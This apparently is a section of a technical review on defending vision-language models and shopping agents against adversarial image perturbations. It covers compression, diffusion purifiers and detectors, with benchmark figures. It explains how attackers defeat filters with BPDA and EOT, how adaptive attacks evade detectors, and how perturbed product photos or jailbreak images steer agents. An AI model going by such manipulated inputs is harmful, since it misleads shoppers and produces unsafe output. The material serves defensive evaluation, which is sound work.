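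Transfer attacks, the kind that operators of closed models mostly face, fall between the two. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, used public models to compute perturbations of 16/255 that make one picture pass for another, then tested them on four open VLMs. An attack succeeded if a language model judged the VLM's descriptions of the perturbed picture and the target picture sufficiently similar. JPEG compression reduced the average success rate of M-Attack-v2, an established method, from 77.6% to 58.2%. Its success rate fell from 72.3% to 46.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 81.7% to 70.0% on LLaVA-1.6-13B. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' own attack fell from 88.6% to 70.1%.

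Their explanation is that older attacks depend on fine surface detail, which compression destroys, while theirs builds the perturbation from coarse structure upward. The claim about older attacks agrees with everything above. The claim about their own attack is harder to accept for JPEG, because MPCAttack, a rival method without the coarse-to-fine stage, lost less under compression (14.0 points against 18.5). Whatever the explanation, the practical point for an operator is that most of their images still got past JPEG, although the attackers did nothing specific to counter it.

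### Planning for the filter: BPDA and EOT

JPEG and bit-depth reduction block ordinary gradient descent because they round values. If JPEG rounds a coefficient of 35 to 32, changing it to 36 still gives 32. The model's answer doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. With random filters, a gradient computed for one random version of the picture may mislead the attacker about the next. Guo and colleagues counted both the rounding and the randomness as strengths.

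Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around both problems. They called the first "shattered" gradients and the second "stochastic" gradients, terms the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also uses.

Their answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In each round, the attacker runs the current image through the real filter, gives the result to the model and computes the loss. To work out the gradient, the attacker then pretends that the filter did nothing. This is a fair approximation, because a useful filter *g* has to leave the picture looking much the same, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. In symbols, with *f* for the model's loss,

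∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*(*z*), evaluated at *z* = *g*(*x*).

If the gradient at the compressed image indicates that a larger coefficient would help the attacker, the attack raises the coefficient from 35 to 36, 37 and onward. The decoded value stays the same until the coefficient passes 40. JPEG then decodes it to 48, so the rounding meant to stop the perturbation amplifies it, and the model's output changes. Single steps are often slightly wrong, so the search needs more of them, but the errors average out.

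If a filter changes the picture too much for the attacker to treat it as doing nothing, the attacker replaces it with a similar smooth function in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, but still runs the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both passes against two other defenses, the attack became many times less effective against one and useless against the other. A tester who does the same may therefore overestimate how well a filter resists attack.

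For random filters, the answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker gives up on predicting which version the model will receive and looks for one perturbation that works on average:

minimize E<sub>t</sub>[*L*(*F*(*t*(*x* + δ)), attacker's answer)],

where *t* is a random draw of the filter and E<sub>t</sub> is the average over such draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws a few random versions, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. Seip and Hein's seller does much the same when averaging over the five places where the photo might appear in the grid.

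An attacker doesn't have to go through all 12,528 versions, because many of them differ by only a pixel or two, and fresh random samples at each step represent the rest well enough. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack that accounts for every version as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack used a small fixed set of versions and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT cut that to 0.0% at a budget of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten. Against another randomized defense, ten samples per step were enough.

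Athalye and colleagues also defeated Guo and colleagues' filters, using BPDA against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, EOT against random cropping, and both against the methods that rebuild the image. Accuracy under the strongest of the five filters fell to 0%, even at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven relied on making gradients unusable to attackers, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

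The same paper lists signs that a filter is hiding the gradient without removing the weakness. A tester should be suspicious if:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access;
- random guessing within the budget finds harmful perturbations that the gradient search missed;
- a much larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.

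### How much an informed attacker recovers on agents

To test their four agents, Seip and Hein recomputed the perturbations with a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 75 in the search, then evaluated them under real JPEG at the same quality.

| Attack success rate | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| JPEG, attacker unaware | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% | 22.6% |
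| JPEG, attacker accounts for it | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% | 41.3% |

On Qwen3-VL, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 21.6%, then recovered to 53.3%. The recovery was much smaller on GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, where the attacker's success rate ended up 10 to 14 points above the clean baseline. So JPEG held back an informed attacker to some extent. This makes sense because a perturbation that has to survive compression can't rely on the fine patterns that JPEG rounds away.

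The classifier results suggest that an attacker who searched harder could exceed 41.3%, though. The experiment was a first attempt, meant to show that recovery is possible. Even at 41.3%, the seller's product gets picked about twice as often as it would with a clean photo.

Keeping the quality setting secret doesn't help much either, because an attacker can treat it as one more random choice and average over the likely values. Stacking several transformations may also add little, since Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. They also reject the argument that such attacks take too long to compute. A filter that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes a second. A seller needs to perturb a photo only once and can then show it to every agent that visits the shop.

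Some attackers will design perturbations to survive JPEG compression without knowing about the filter, because many websites recompress uploaded photos to save space, and a perturbation that doesn't survive this is useless to the attacker.

### What a transformation is still good for

A transformation stops careless attacks. Someone who downloads published attack code, runs it on an open model and uploads the result may well produce a perturbation as fragile as those Seip and Hein first tested. The same goes for old perturbed images still in circulation, which their makers can no longer adapt. The filter handles many of these images with a few lines of code and no graphics processor.

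How much these transformations reduce accuracy on clean images depends on the setting. Blur caused no loss on Han and colleagues' tasks, and random resizing lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' classifiers by less than three points, but JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered that of Han and colleagues' agents by more than ten. Milder compression looks like the better choice. In Seip and Hein's test, the average attack success rate was 28.0% at quality 90 and 22.6% at quality 75, so the milder setting provided most of the protection. Its effect on clean accuracy is still unknown, and operators should measure it on their own pages before switching it on. A later section compares transformations with purifiers at equal loss of clean accuracy.

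Like other filters, compression should come after the final resizing and leave prices and other small text intact. Feature squeezing, a detection method, uses the same operations to check whether the model's answer changes when the image is simplified.

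## Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion purifier uses a network that has learned from a large collection of photographs what pictures normally look like, whereas JPEG compression and blur apply the same fixed rule to every picture. The purifier covers the perturbation with random noise, then removes the noise to produce a similar picture. Against attackers who don't know about the filter, this works much better than JPEG on larger perturbations, but it can also change small details that the assistant needs.

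### Adding noise and removing it again

Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise of a known strength to ordinary pictures and adjusting the network until it can estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A purifier starts partway through this process, using the incoming picture with some noise added.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this method under the name DiffPure and tested it on image classifiers. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), DiffPure was the first purifier to use a pretrained diffusion model in this way, although another group developed a very similar idea at the same time. The noising step is a weighted sum:

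*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) · *x* + √(1 − α(*t*)) · ε.

Here *x* is the incoming picture, including any perturbation, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The depth *t* runs from 0, where the picture is unchanged, to 1, where almost nothing but noise remains. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, use a common schedule in which the rate of adding noise rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. This gives

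α(*t*) = exp(−0.1*t* − 9.95*t*²).

DiffPure's standard depth against perturbations with a pixel budget is *t* = 0.075. At that depth α is about 0.94, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.06, or about 0.25. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so 0.25 is about 32 of the 255 pixel steps, four times a budget of 8/255.

Suppose the attacker has raised a red value from 120 to 128. After noise is added, it falls between about 66 and 190 in 95% of draws, while an untouched value of 120 falls between about 58 and 182. The ranges overlap so much that it is hard to tell from the noisy value whether the attacker changed it.

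The denoiser then estimates the noise in the picture. Subtracting this estimate, ε̂, gives a guess at the picture underneath:

*x̂* = (*x*(*t*) − √(1 − α) · ε̂) / √α.

Removing all the noise in one step tends to blur the image, so most purifiers remove part of it, estimate again, and repeat until *t* reaches 0. Because the noise is random, the same image comes out slightly different each time.

The purified picture is a reconstruction, and it can differ from the original by more than the attacked picture did. Fu and colleagues compared purified photographs with the clean originals after an attack that could change each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255. In one of their tests, the image-quality score for DiffPure corresponds to a typical error of about 14 steps per color value, more than three times the attacker's limit. The model still does better on the purified picture than on the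 attacked one because the purifier's errors, like added noise, aren't chosen to mislead it.

### How much noise to add

| Depth *t* | Share of the picture's contrast left | Noise, in pixel steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 18 |
| 0.075 | 97% | 32 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 59 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 114 |

With too little noise, the denoiser treats the perturbation as part of the picture and preserves it. Broad changes are the hardest to remove, as with blur. If an attacker raises the brightness of a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 8 steps, noise of 32 steps hides the change in any single pixel. But the denoiser draws on neighboring pixels, and averaging over the patch reduces the noise to about 3 steps, so the change stands out again. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* acknowledges a related limit in DiffPure, which can't defend against color-related corruptions because diffusion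 models are sensitive to image colors.

If too much noise is added, the purifier can't recover the original details and generates new ones in their place. The output may show a plausible jacket that isn't the one the seller photographed, or a price tag with different digits.

Fu and colleagues tested DiffPure at two depths on photographs from COCO, a standard collection with captions written by people. They scored LLaVA-1.5's captions with CIDEr, a measure that can exceed 100 and is higher when a caption shares phrases with those people wrote for the same picture. After an attack at 4/255, the captions scored 111.0 at a depth of 0.02 and 105.0 at the standard depth of 0.075, so the standard depth removed more than it needed to. But after a stronger attack at 8/255, designed to account for the purifier, the standard depth scored 6.5 points higher than the shallower one.

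*DP^2-VL* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a case where the attacker uses the purifier. It perturbs private photographs so that someone who trains a VLM on them can't learn who knows whom. A hundred steps of DiffPure weakened this protection noticeably, and more than JPEG compression did. Further steps weakened it only a little more, possibly because they also distorted the content.

Some later purifiers steer the denoiser back toward the input image, which lets them add more noise without losing the subject. However, the input image still contains the perturbation.

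### DiffCAP: adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffCAP, a purifier that Fu and colleagues designed for VLMs, chooses the diffusion depth separately for each image. It uses CLIP's embedding, a vector that summarizes the whole picture.

1. Compute the embedding of the incoming image.
2. Increase the depth by 0.01, add the corresponding noise and compute the embedding again.
3. If the new embedding and the previous one have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.
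4. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model.

DiffCAP sets its threshold by calibrating on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. It adds noise to both images in each pair and records how similar successive embeddings are. When the similarities for clean and attacked images become statistically indistinguishable, it takes the average for the clean images as the threshold. The threshold hardly depends on the data used, coming out at 0.95 for color photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches. DiffCAP usually stops adding noise well short of DiffPure's 0.075, so it changes the picture less.

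The stopping rule detects when the embedding stops changing, but the embedding may not have returned to that of the clean image. Two images of almost pure noise also have similar embeddings. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum depth of 0.04 by hand, which suggests that the rule alone stopped too early. An operator doesn't know an incoming image's budget, so they would have to apply that minimum to every image.

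DiffCAP comes with a recovery theorem, which is easy to read as a stronger promise than it is. The theorem concerns a classifier that receives the noisy picture. Let *p*₁ be a lower bound on the chance that this classifier picks the right class for the *clean* picture under the same noise, and *p*₂ an upper bound on the chance of any other class. The classifier's most likely answer for the attacked picture is then also the right class, provided that

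‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)), where σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The left side is the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof uses this bound from randomized smoothing, a method for certifying classifiers under added noise.

This covers only small perturbations. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a very confident classifier, with *p*₁ = 0.999 and *p*₂ = 0.001, σ at DiffPure's depth is about 33 pixel steps, and the right side is about 101 steps. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 color values, that is about a quarter of a step each. Covering a perturbation that changes every value by 4 steps would require a depth of about 0.53, which leaves only a quarter of the picture's contrast.

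The theorem also assumes that multiplying all pixel values by a constant never changes the classifier's answer, and that the classifier recognizes the clean picture at every depth. At *t* = 1 less than 1% of the contrast is left, so the second assumption can't hold for real pictures. The theorem doesn't cover the denoised picture or the text a VLM writes about it. Fu and colleagues expect the denoiser to restore a clean image from the noisy one, but they don't prove that it will, so the evidence for DiffCAP comes from its test results.

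### DiffCAP against attackers who ignore the filter

In the main tests, the attackers had access to the VLM's gradients but did not know about the filter. They ran untargeted attacks on captions and answers, with up to 100 search steps per attempt. The table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO photographs. Without an attack or a filter, the model scores 115.5.

| Defense | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
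|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| FARE (adversarially trained encoder) | 57.1 | 40.9 | Not tested |
| JPEG with learned settings | 106.4 | 77.2 | 5.0 |
| DiffPure | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 |
| DiffCAP | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 |

Learned JPEG almost matches DiffPure at a perturbation size of 2/255 but is useless at 16/255, where both diffusion purifiers still restore most of the score. This is the best reason to use a diffusion model, since product photos can tolerate large perturbations without looking wrong to shoppers. DiffCAP scores 116.9, which is 1.4 points above the score for clean, unfiltered images, but with only 500 images that gap may well be noise.

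Purifiers do worse when the answer depends on small text. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 37.1% correctly on clean pictures and none after an attack at 4/255. DiffCAP restored accuracy to 28.9%, DiffPure to 22.2% and learned JPEG to 21.1%. At 2/255, learned JPEG reached 27.2% and DiffPure 22.0%. With DiffPure applied, accuracy is about the same on attacked pictures as on clean ones, so most of the remaining loss comes from the purifier.

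Fu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, the kind the webshop seller needs, on MiniGPT-4, using perturbations computed on CLIP encoders. They measured how similar the model's answers were to a caption the attacker chose. The similarity was 0.42 for clean pictures and rose to 0.73 after the attack. DiffCAP again removed most of the attack's effect, bringing the similarity down to 0.47.

These results all come from old models, as LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and OpenFlamingo, the other captioning model in the tests, date from 2023. The test images were mostly everyday photographs, like those used to train common diffusion models, and a screenshot full of prices and buttons is harder to clean.

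### Training the model to tolerate leftover noise

Light purification keeps more of the picture but leaves some noise. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, argue that this leftover noise is itself a problem, because many VLMs were never trained on noisy images. They studied jailbreaks, attacks that lead a model to produce content it should refuse, and measured how often a perturbed picture led to toxic text.

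With a clean picture, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic responses to 34.8% of the prompts. Attacked pictures raised this to between 53.6% and 67.2%, depending on the perturbation budget. DiffPure at 50 steps, roughly a depth of 0.05, lowered the rate to about 45% for all the attacked pictures. A clean picture with random noise added gave 44.1%. So after purification, the computed perturbation seems to have affected the model much like random noise, which still made MiniGPT-4 more toxic.

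DiffPure-VLM combines light purification with extra training of the vision encoder. This training used 4,467 general examples and 2,000 safety examples, with random noise added to 70% of the training images, and took about three hours on one graphics processor. The table shows the share of toxic responses from the retrained models at an attack budget of 32/255.

| Retrained model | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Attacked picture after purification |
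|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Purification brings every model close to its rate for clean pictures. The noisy training's contribution is less clear, because the safety examples alone would make a model less toxic, and MiniGPT-4's rate on clean pictures fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues also purified pictures for a version of LLaVA that had safety training without the noise. Its rate fell from 70.4% to 51.1%, against 50.3% on clean pictures, so it didn't need the noisy training to return to its baseline. That training may matter more for the other two models, which were more sensitive to random noise.

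The idea is probably most useful to a company that runs its own model and wants to purify lightly to keep text readable.

### F3 and CLIPure: cleaning without rebuilding the picture

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLM itself, instead of a diffusion model, to determine how to change the pixels. The method examines attention, the weight the language model gives each image token as it produces the first word of its answer, which differs between attacked and clean images.

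F3 makes a copy of the incoming image and adds random noise of up to 16/255. It runs both versions through the VLM and records the attention, *A*. It then computes *g*, the gradient of the difference between the two attention patterns, and changes the incoming image in one step:

*x* ← *x* − β · *w* · sign(*g*).

The limit β is 32/255 in the strongest setting, and the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, varies from pixel to pixel with the gradient. The result looks noisier than the attacked picture, but the model answers better. On InstructBLIP, an older VLM, the score on general questions about photographs was 76.0 for clean pictures, 24.9 after an unaware attack and 54.7 when F3 was applied to the attacked pictures. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, F3 raised the score from 22.7 to 47.6, still far below the clean score of 80.5.

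The proposed explanation for F3 is that the noisy copy's attention is closer to the clean picture's, so moving the attacked picture's attention toward it helps undo the attack. But in one of F3's own experiments, where the copy had noise of only 2/255, its attention was no closer to the clean pattern than the attacked picture's was, and F3 still reached 52.3. Moving attention away from the attacker's pattern may matter more than whether it ends up closer to the clean one.

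F3 scored lower than DiffPure on the photograph questions for InstructBLIP (52.5 against 61.6) but higher on questions about ImageNet pictures (65.1% against 59.9%). F3 accepts images of any size, while DiffPure's diffusion models work at a fixed resolution. Those models also suit only the kind of picture they were trained on. One trained on natural scenes can distort faces, and may also distort charts and documents. But F3 needs gradients from the VLM, so it can't protect a model that the operator rents.

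*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) cleans CLIP's embedding of the image instead of the pixels. The simpler version turns the embedding in small steps toward that of a caption that names no object, "a photo of a." The idea is that attacked pictures have embeddings that match no ordinary caption well, so moving them toward a generic caption brings them back among the embeddings of normal pictures. A second version uses a diffusion model that generates embeddings.

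CLIPure was built for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the label whose text best matches the picture, and it works well for that task. In Fu and colleagues' tests at 4/255, CLIP correctly classified 84.6% of a set of artistic renditions with CLIPure, 81.1% with DiffCAP and 79.7% with DiffPure. But when they used CLIPure for captioning with LLaVA-1.5, the CIDEr score was 3.4, barely above the 3.1 without a defense.

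The likely reason is that CLIP classifies with one summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA relies mainly on the separate vectors for the patches, which CLIPure doesn't change. A good result on CLIP classification is therefore poor evidence that a filter will protect an assistant.

### Changing the prompt as well as the image

Two other systems add text defenses to the image purifier. One of them, *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), defends against jailbreaks in three stages. DiffPure's model cleans the picture, a language model rewrites the user's request, and a small model trained to make the VLM respond safely adds a closing sentence. On LLaVA-1.5, an attack that altered both image and text succeeded in 61.0% of cases without a defense. DiffPure alone reduced this to 32.5%, DiffPure with a safety instruction to 11.8%, and the full system to 4.7%.

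Cleaning the image remained important, because without it the rewriting and the added sentence let 15.4% of attacks through. But the attackers in these tests wanted harmful text, and the system teaches the VLM to recognize harmful requests. In the webshop, where the request is harmless, the defense would depend almost entirely on the image purifier.

In *CoDefend*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) train their purifier on pairs of attacked and clean images. They start from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and train it with the instruction to remove the adversarial noise. A language model also writes protective text to go before the user's question.

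In the tests, DiffPure and CoDefend reduced the success rate of every targeted attack to zero. They differed in how well the VLM could still answer questions. The table shows question accuracy after training on only one type of attack. The BLIP-2 test used that type, and the other two tests used a different one.

| Model | No defense | DiffPure | CoDefend, image only | CoDefend, image and prompt |
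|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 23.1% | 52.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| BLIP | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

Training on attacks improved image cleaning on two of these models, including against a type of attack missing from the training data. The prompt change barely helped on BLIP-2 and reduced accuracy on BLIP by six points, so an operator could reasonably leave it out. The tests are small, with 121 images for BLIP-2, and the models are again old. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have broken DiffPure and that nobody has published one against CoDefend. Until someone has tried, the lack of a published attack is little evidence that CoDefend is strong.

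### Purifiers on newer models

Two papers from 2026 test diffusion purifiers on more recent VLMs, and their results differ widely. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests four filters against its own transfer attack on eight VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Kimi-VL and GPT-4o. DiffPure was the best of the four but only reduced the average attack success rate from 43.3% to 25.8%. Reducing the number of colors lowered it to 42.0%. The attack kept about 60% of its success rate under DiffPure, far more than the results on LLaVA-1.5 would suggest. Perturbations that transfer well may depend less on fragile detail. The average also combines very different results, since the unfiltered attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with OpenFlamingo and 16.6% with GPT-4o.

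Lin and colleagues tested DiffCAP and several other purifiers with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They cut each page into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, purified each tile and blended the edges, so that they didn't have to shrink the whole page to the diffusion model's input size. On shop pages with perturbations of up to 64/255, a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept 85% of the agent's choices correct, compared with at most 40% for transformations that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than it did.

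Divide-and-Conquer uses a depth of 0.4 in the regions the model attends to most and 0.2 elsewhere, which adds far more noise than DiffPure. On these pages, choosing the regions or the depth from each image gave no more protection than one fixed depth that degraded performance on clean images by a similar amount. A fixed depth is therefore the simpler starting point for an operator who expects large perturbations in product photos. DiffCAP's adjustable depth is easier to justify when small perturbations are the main concern and the pictures contain detail worth keeping.

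## Flagging suspicious images: how detectors work, how they are evaded and how often they err

An ordinary image that passes a detector loses no detail, unlike one that goes through a purifier. However, detectors miss some attacks and wrongly flag some ordinary images.

Nearly every detector computes a score for the image and compares it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Many papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

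A detector with a high AUROC can still be hard to use. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 95% then catches about 75% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but only half at 1%.

### Pixel statistics

The cheapest signals come from the image file itself. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, start from the picture's frequency spectrum, which gives the strength *M* of each wave pattern in it, from broad to fine. They compute two numbers:

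- The energy ratio is the sum of *M*² over the finer patterns, divided by the same sum over the broadest ones (those within a radius of 8 around zero frequency).
- The entropy term is Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is each pattern's share of the total strength. Four equally strong patterns give −1.39. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the result is −0.17.

The score is the average of the two. The paper's text reverses the direction of the entropy term by associating evenly spread spectra with values near zero. Anyone implementing this should use their own images to determine which side of the threshold is suspicious.

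The main test used 25 ordinary photographs and 300 images with hidden instructions. These instructions are perturbations that leave the model able to answer questions about the picture but change the language, tone or political slant of its answers, or add spam. On LLaVA-1.6, the energy ratio alone had an AUROC of 66.7%, the entropy term 83.2% and the combined score 86.5%. The combined result is respectable for a method that needs no access to the model and very little computation.

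But a spectrum also depends on what the picture shows and how the file was processed. A jacket on a white background has much less fine detail than one on a gravel path, and compression removes more detail. Such statistics can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector that separated clean from attacked images of handwritten digits by their statistical components. It worked because the border pixels were almost always exactly zero in clean images and slightly positive in attacked ones. They found no detectable difference between clean and attacked versions of small color photographs.

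### Answers that change when the picture does

Small changes to an image often disrupt a computed perturbation, so another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. Xu, Evans and Qi introduced *feature squeezing* in 2017 for image classifiers. The detector runs the classifier on the original and on simplified copies, for example with fewer colors or a slight blur. For each copy, it adds up the differences in class probabilities from the original, and it flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. It would probably flag an image if the classifier's probability for "jacket" fell from 90% on the original to 20% on a copy.

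A VLM that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so in *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) adapted feature squeezing to compare captions instead. This adapted version correctly distinguished clean from attacked images in 51% to 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

*JailGuard* (2023) compares whole answers and covers attacks through text as well as images. It has 18 ways of altering the input, and its test set contains 11,000 samples from 15 kinds of attack. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, set out its calculation, which they reuse:

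1. Alter the input in several ways and get the model's answer to each version.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with a small language model and compute the similarity *S* between every pair of answers.
3. Divide each answer's similarities by their sum, which gives a list of shares *Q*.
4. Compare every two lists by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ/*Q*ⱼ), and flag the input if any value exceeds a threshold.

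Suppose two of three answers describe a jacket and have a similarity of 0.9, while the third describes a watch and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. The divergence is 0.005 between the two jacket answers and 0.85 between the first jacket answer and the watch answer.

Comparing a model's answers to several versions of an input requires access only to those answers, so it works with a rented model, but each extra version is another paid query. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, JailGuard had an AUROC of 88.5% against jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.6 and 82.9% on Phi-3, but only 66.6% and 71.8% against hidden instructions. This is probably because those perturbations leave the description of the picture correct, so the answers still largely agree. *JailGuard* warns that detection may not remain effective against unseen attacks and advises users to tune the settings to their own system.

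VALD avoids most of the queries by first comparing image encodings. It makes ten altered copies of the image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and encodes them in one batch. If their average similarity to the original's encoding is high enough, the image passes and the model answers as usual. Only the remaining images go on to the comparison of answers. The operator sets the threshold for this first check so that it flags 5% of clean images, which requires no examples of attacks.

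Kadvil and colleagues tested the detector VALD against three attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture. VALD caught at least 99% of the attacked images on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and 91% to 99% on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. It wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean images on LLaVA-1.5, 4.6% on MiniGPT-v2 and 7.0% on Qwen3-VL-4B. The 7.0% exceeds the 5% that the first-stage threshold was meant to allow, even though the test used ordinary photographs from a standard collection. The false-alarm rate would probably miss that target by at least as much on product photos or screenshots.

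### Redrawing the picture from its caption

MirrorCheck tests whether a vision-language model's description fits the image. The model writes a caption, a text-to-image model draws a new picture from it, and an image encoder such as CLIP compares the new picture with the original. If an attacked photo of a jacket leads the vision-language model to write "a red fire hydrant", the new picture shows a hydrant and its similarity to the original is low.

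The basic version averages the similarity over five encoders. Across four older VLMs and two kinds of attack, it caught 78% to 91% of attacked images and wrongly flagged about 9% to 22% of clean ones. Fares and colleagues set each threshold where the gap between those two rates was largest, which requires attacked examples and gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight. In a later comparison, accuracy ranged from 98% on UniDiffuser to 66% on MiniGPT-4.

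Like JailGuard, it needs no access to the model's internals. It takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Redrawing the image in 10 steps instead of 50 cuts this to 1.2 seconds, with what the paper calls a little loss in detection. It works best on single photographs, because a short caption can't describe a shop page in enough detail to redraw it.

MirrorCheck also fails when the caption is correct. In an independent test, Zhong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 71.8% and 73.7% against hidden instructions on their two models. Seip and Hein's webshop attack would probably evade MirrorCheck too, because the jacket the agent is drawn toward still looks like a jacket and can be captioned correctly.

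### Signals inside the model

The second half of DE-FIVE uses the vision encoder's output. It makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% of the picture masked, and averages their encodings. Subtracting the full image's encoding from this average gives a vector that describes how masking changes the encoding. The operator computes this vector for 32 known malicious images and averages the results into a reference. A new image counts as suspicious if its vector points in a similar direction to the reference.

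This part alone had an AUROC of 92.2% against hidden instructions on LLaVA-1.6, or 94.7% with 64 reference images. Combined with the pixel statistics, it reached about 95% on both LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3, and slightly more against jailbreaks. Zhong and colleagues chose the weights of the two parts using the test results, but one fixed weight for both kinds of attack would have lowered the score by less than half a point. A bigger problem is that the test had only 25 clean images. A single false alarm among them is a rate of 4%, so the test can't show whether DE-FIVE is usable at a false alarm rate of 1%.

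Several other detectors also work from encodings or activations:

- VLMGuard estimates from a model's internal representations which unlabeled inputs are malicious, then trains a classifier on those estimates. In the DE-FIVE tests its AUROC was 92% to 93% against hidden instructions and 94% to 96% against jailbreaks. It depends on a well-chosen mix of clean and malicious training data, which an operator may not know how to set.
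- CIDER measures how well the encodings of the image and the text match, before and after a diffusion model denoises the image. In Fares and colleagues' comparison it was right in 77% to 87% of cases.
- HiddenDetect monitors hidden states for signs of a jailbreak. It seems a poor fit for the webshop, where neither the request nor the answer is harmful.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to each of 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and so on. The method condenses the pattern of similarities, and its stability under three weak transformations, into 43 numbers. A small network trained on clean and attacked images then classifies the image as clean or attacked in about 30 milliseconds. In one test on small photographs, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked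 images at a 5% false positive rate. When it was trained on one kind of attack and tested on four others, its AUROC was at least 90%.

The table compares the detectors with the most detailed results. Their tests used different images and attacks, so the figures don't rank them.

| Detector | What it needs | Result against unaware attackers | False positive rate | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
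| JailGuard | Several answers per input | AUROC 67–72% (hidden instructions), 83–88% (jailbreaks) | Not given in these tests | None in these tests |
| VALD | Vision encoder, then several answers | 91–99.9% caught | 4–7% | One attack that anticipates cropping |
| MirrorCheck, basic | One answer, image generator, encoders | 78–91% caught | 9–22% | Yes, by its designers |
| DE-FIVE | Vision encoder, 32 known attacks | AUROC about 95% | Not given | None |
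| Response profiles | CLIP-style model, training attacks | 93% caught in one test | 5% | Yes, AUROC falls to 77–86% |

### How attackers evade detectors

An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search. Carlini and Wagner did this by merging the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial". If *Z* is the highest score among the ordinary classes and *D* is the detector's output, positive for a flag, the extra class gets the score

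(*D* + 1) · *Z*.

With *Z* = 10, the extra class scores 15 and wins when *D* = 0.5, but scores 5 and loses when *D* = −0.5. An ordinary gradient search for the attacker's class therefore has to both fool the classifier and avoid detection.

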